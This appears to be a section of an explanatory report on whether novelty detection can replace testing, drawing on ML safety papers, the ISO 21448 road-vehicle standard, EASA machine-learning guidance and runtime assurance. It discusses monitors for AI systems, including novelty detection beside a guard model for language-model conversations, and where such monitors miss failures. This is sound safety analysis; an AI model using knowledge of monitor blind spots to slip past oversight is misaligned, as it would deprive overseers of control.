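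Novelty detection is indispensable but not sufficient, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also calls for much more testing in unusual conditions. It recommends benchmarks with extreme events, including simulated ones, that reveal where systems fail. It gives the example of stop signs, which can appear on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. A car that stopped or called for help at every such sign would be little use, so developers also have to train it to handle them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that operators need to know what caused an anomaly and whether it is a nuisance or a hazard, which a novelty score alone cannot establish.

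Feng and colleagues likewise want novelty detection to become a standard part of monitoring, alongside a guard model. They accept that it will flag harmless conversations but argue that this may be worthwhile if it catches catastrophic failures. They expect the second term of the risk sum to fall by more than the third rises. Their results support a fall in the second term for some kinds of misbehaviour, but they did not measure the harm from blocking or delaying harmless conversations.

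Guérin and colleagues warn that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety. This can happen because an OOD benchmark measures only two of the six quantities in the risk sum, the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Guérin and colleagues instead judge a monitor by the errors it catches. That standard also reflects how the system behaves on the inputs the monitor accepts, but applying it requires testing the system in unfamiliar situations.

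### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers face the same problem, because they cannot list everything that may happen on a road. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), international standard 21448, deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken. For example, an emergency brake might work as designed but stop the car on a motorway because the camera has mistaken a plastic bag for a child. The standard attributes such hazards to shortcomings in the system's specification or performance, and aims to ensure that they pose no unreasonable risk.

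The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the most troublesome, so developers search for them, for instance by driving on public roads or varying conditions in simulation, in order to handle them as known ones. They then evaluate the remaining risk before recommending release, and continue to look for and fix problems while the cars are in use. A novelty detector could help, particularly after release, but developers would still have to search for unknown hazards and estimate the remaining risk.

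That estimate requires a lot of driving when the harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that unknown scenarios cause harm less than once in 10 million hours, a carmaker would need about 30 million hours of representative driving without such harm. The 2022 edition of the standard is still current, but ISO is preparing a second edition, which was a working draft in July 2026.

### Guidance for aviation

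The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both testing and detection in its guidance on machine learning, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024. Developers first define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a machine-learning component is meant to work, and test the component across it. They also build the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain in both range and distribution. In addition, EASA asks for data from operation, which developers can use to detect gradual drift.

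A developer who monitors a system for novel inputs must still test it in new conditions. If an approved system moves to another airport, for example, it may need a new approval, and EASA expects the developer to revisit the domain's boundaries and collect data for the new conditions.

Even inside the domain, testing cannot cover every combination of conditions. EASA asks developers to evaluate performance with coverage of all pairs of parameters. Five parameters, such as altitude and visibility, each divided into four ranges, form 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of ranges. A system could then pass tests with low sun and a wet runway, low sun and a steep approach, and a wet runway and a steep approach, without being tested on all three together. A monitor that checks each parameter separately would accept that untested combination. EASA separately asks for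 coverage of the whole domain when developers check that the model's output is stable.

EASA also limits how much can depend on such components. Aviation has five levels of criticality for airborne systems, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Its 2024 guidance initially excludes machine learning from levels A and B, and restricts unsupervised learning to level D. Density models and autoencoders learn without labels, so this restriction might rule them out as detectors for a more critical function.

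In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe testing this kind of monitoring at the German Aerospace Center. A drone stood in for an air taxi, and a neural network searched its camera images for puppets representing people on the landing site. The network's domain covered altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The monitor also compared the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of each image with fixed limits and with the training images.

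The flight tests indicated that such monitoring can support performance and safety. But Torens and colleagues set the limits of the domain using the available training data and engineering judgement, so a reading within those limits does not prove that the network works there. An image of a person lying under a grey tarpaulin, taken from an altitude of 30 metres in good light, might pass every check even if the network failed to detect the person.

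Torens and colleagues also describe runtime assurance, which comes closer to replacing tests of the system itself. Under the standard ASTM F3269-21, developers can use it as an alternative route to certification when they cannot show in advance that a complex function is safe. A monitor switches to a recovery function if the complex function's outputs exceed preset limits. In one application, a neural network steers an aircraft along the ground while a monitor checks how far the aircraft strays from the centreline.

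Runtime assurance works for novel inputs because leaving the centreline is dangerous whatever the cause, so the developers do not need to anticipate which strange shadow or painted marking will mislead the network. They do have to specify the danger in advance, measure it with sensors that the same shadow or marking won't mislead, and test the recovery function from every position in which it might have to take over. They therefore have to prove the reliability of the monitor and the recovery function, which are much simpler than the network, instead of the network itself. They cannot rely on a novelty detector in the same way, because its own miss rate depends on inputs nobody has seen.

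In June 2026 EASA (2026) published for comment a proposed third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. The proposal also allows shadow operations, in which a system runs to gather real-world data. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and, as a separate question, how they will detect drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

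Bounding the uncertainty is easier for a landing system than for a general assistant. A sensor can check whether an aircraft is below an altitude limit of 50 metres, and the operator can forbid flights above it. The blog post reports that the proposal allows large language models only under strict limits on criticality and treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present. For an assistant that accepts any request, nobody has yet defined a domain narrow enough to test that still includes most of what people use it for.
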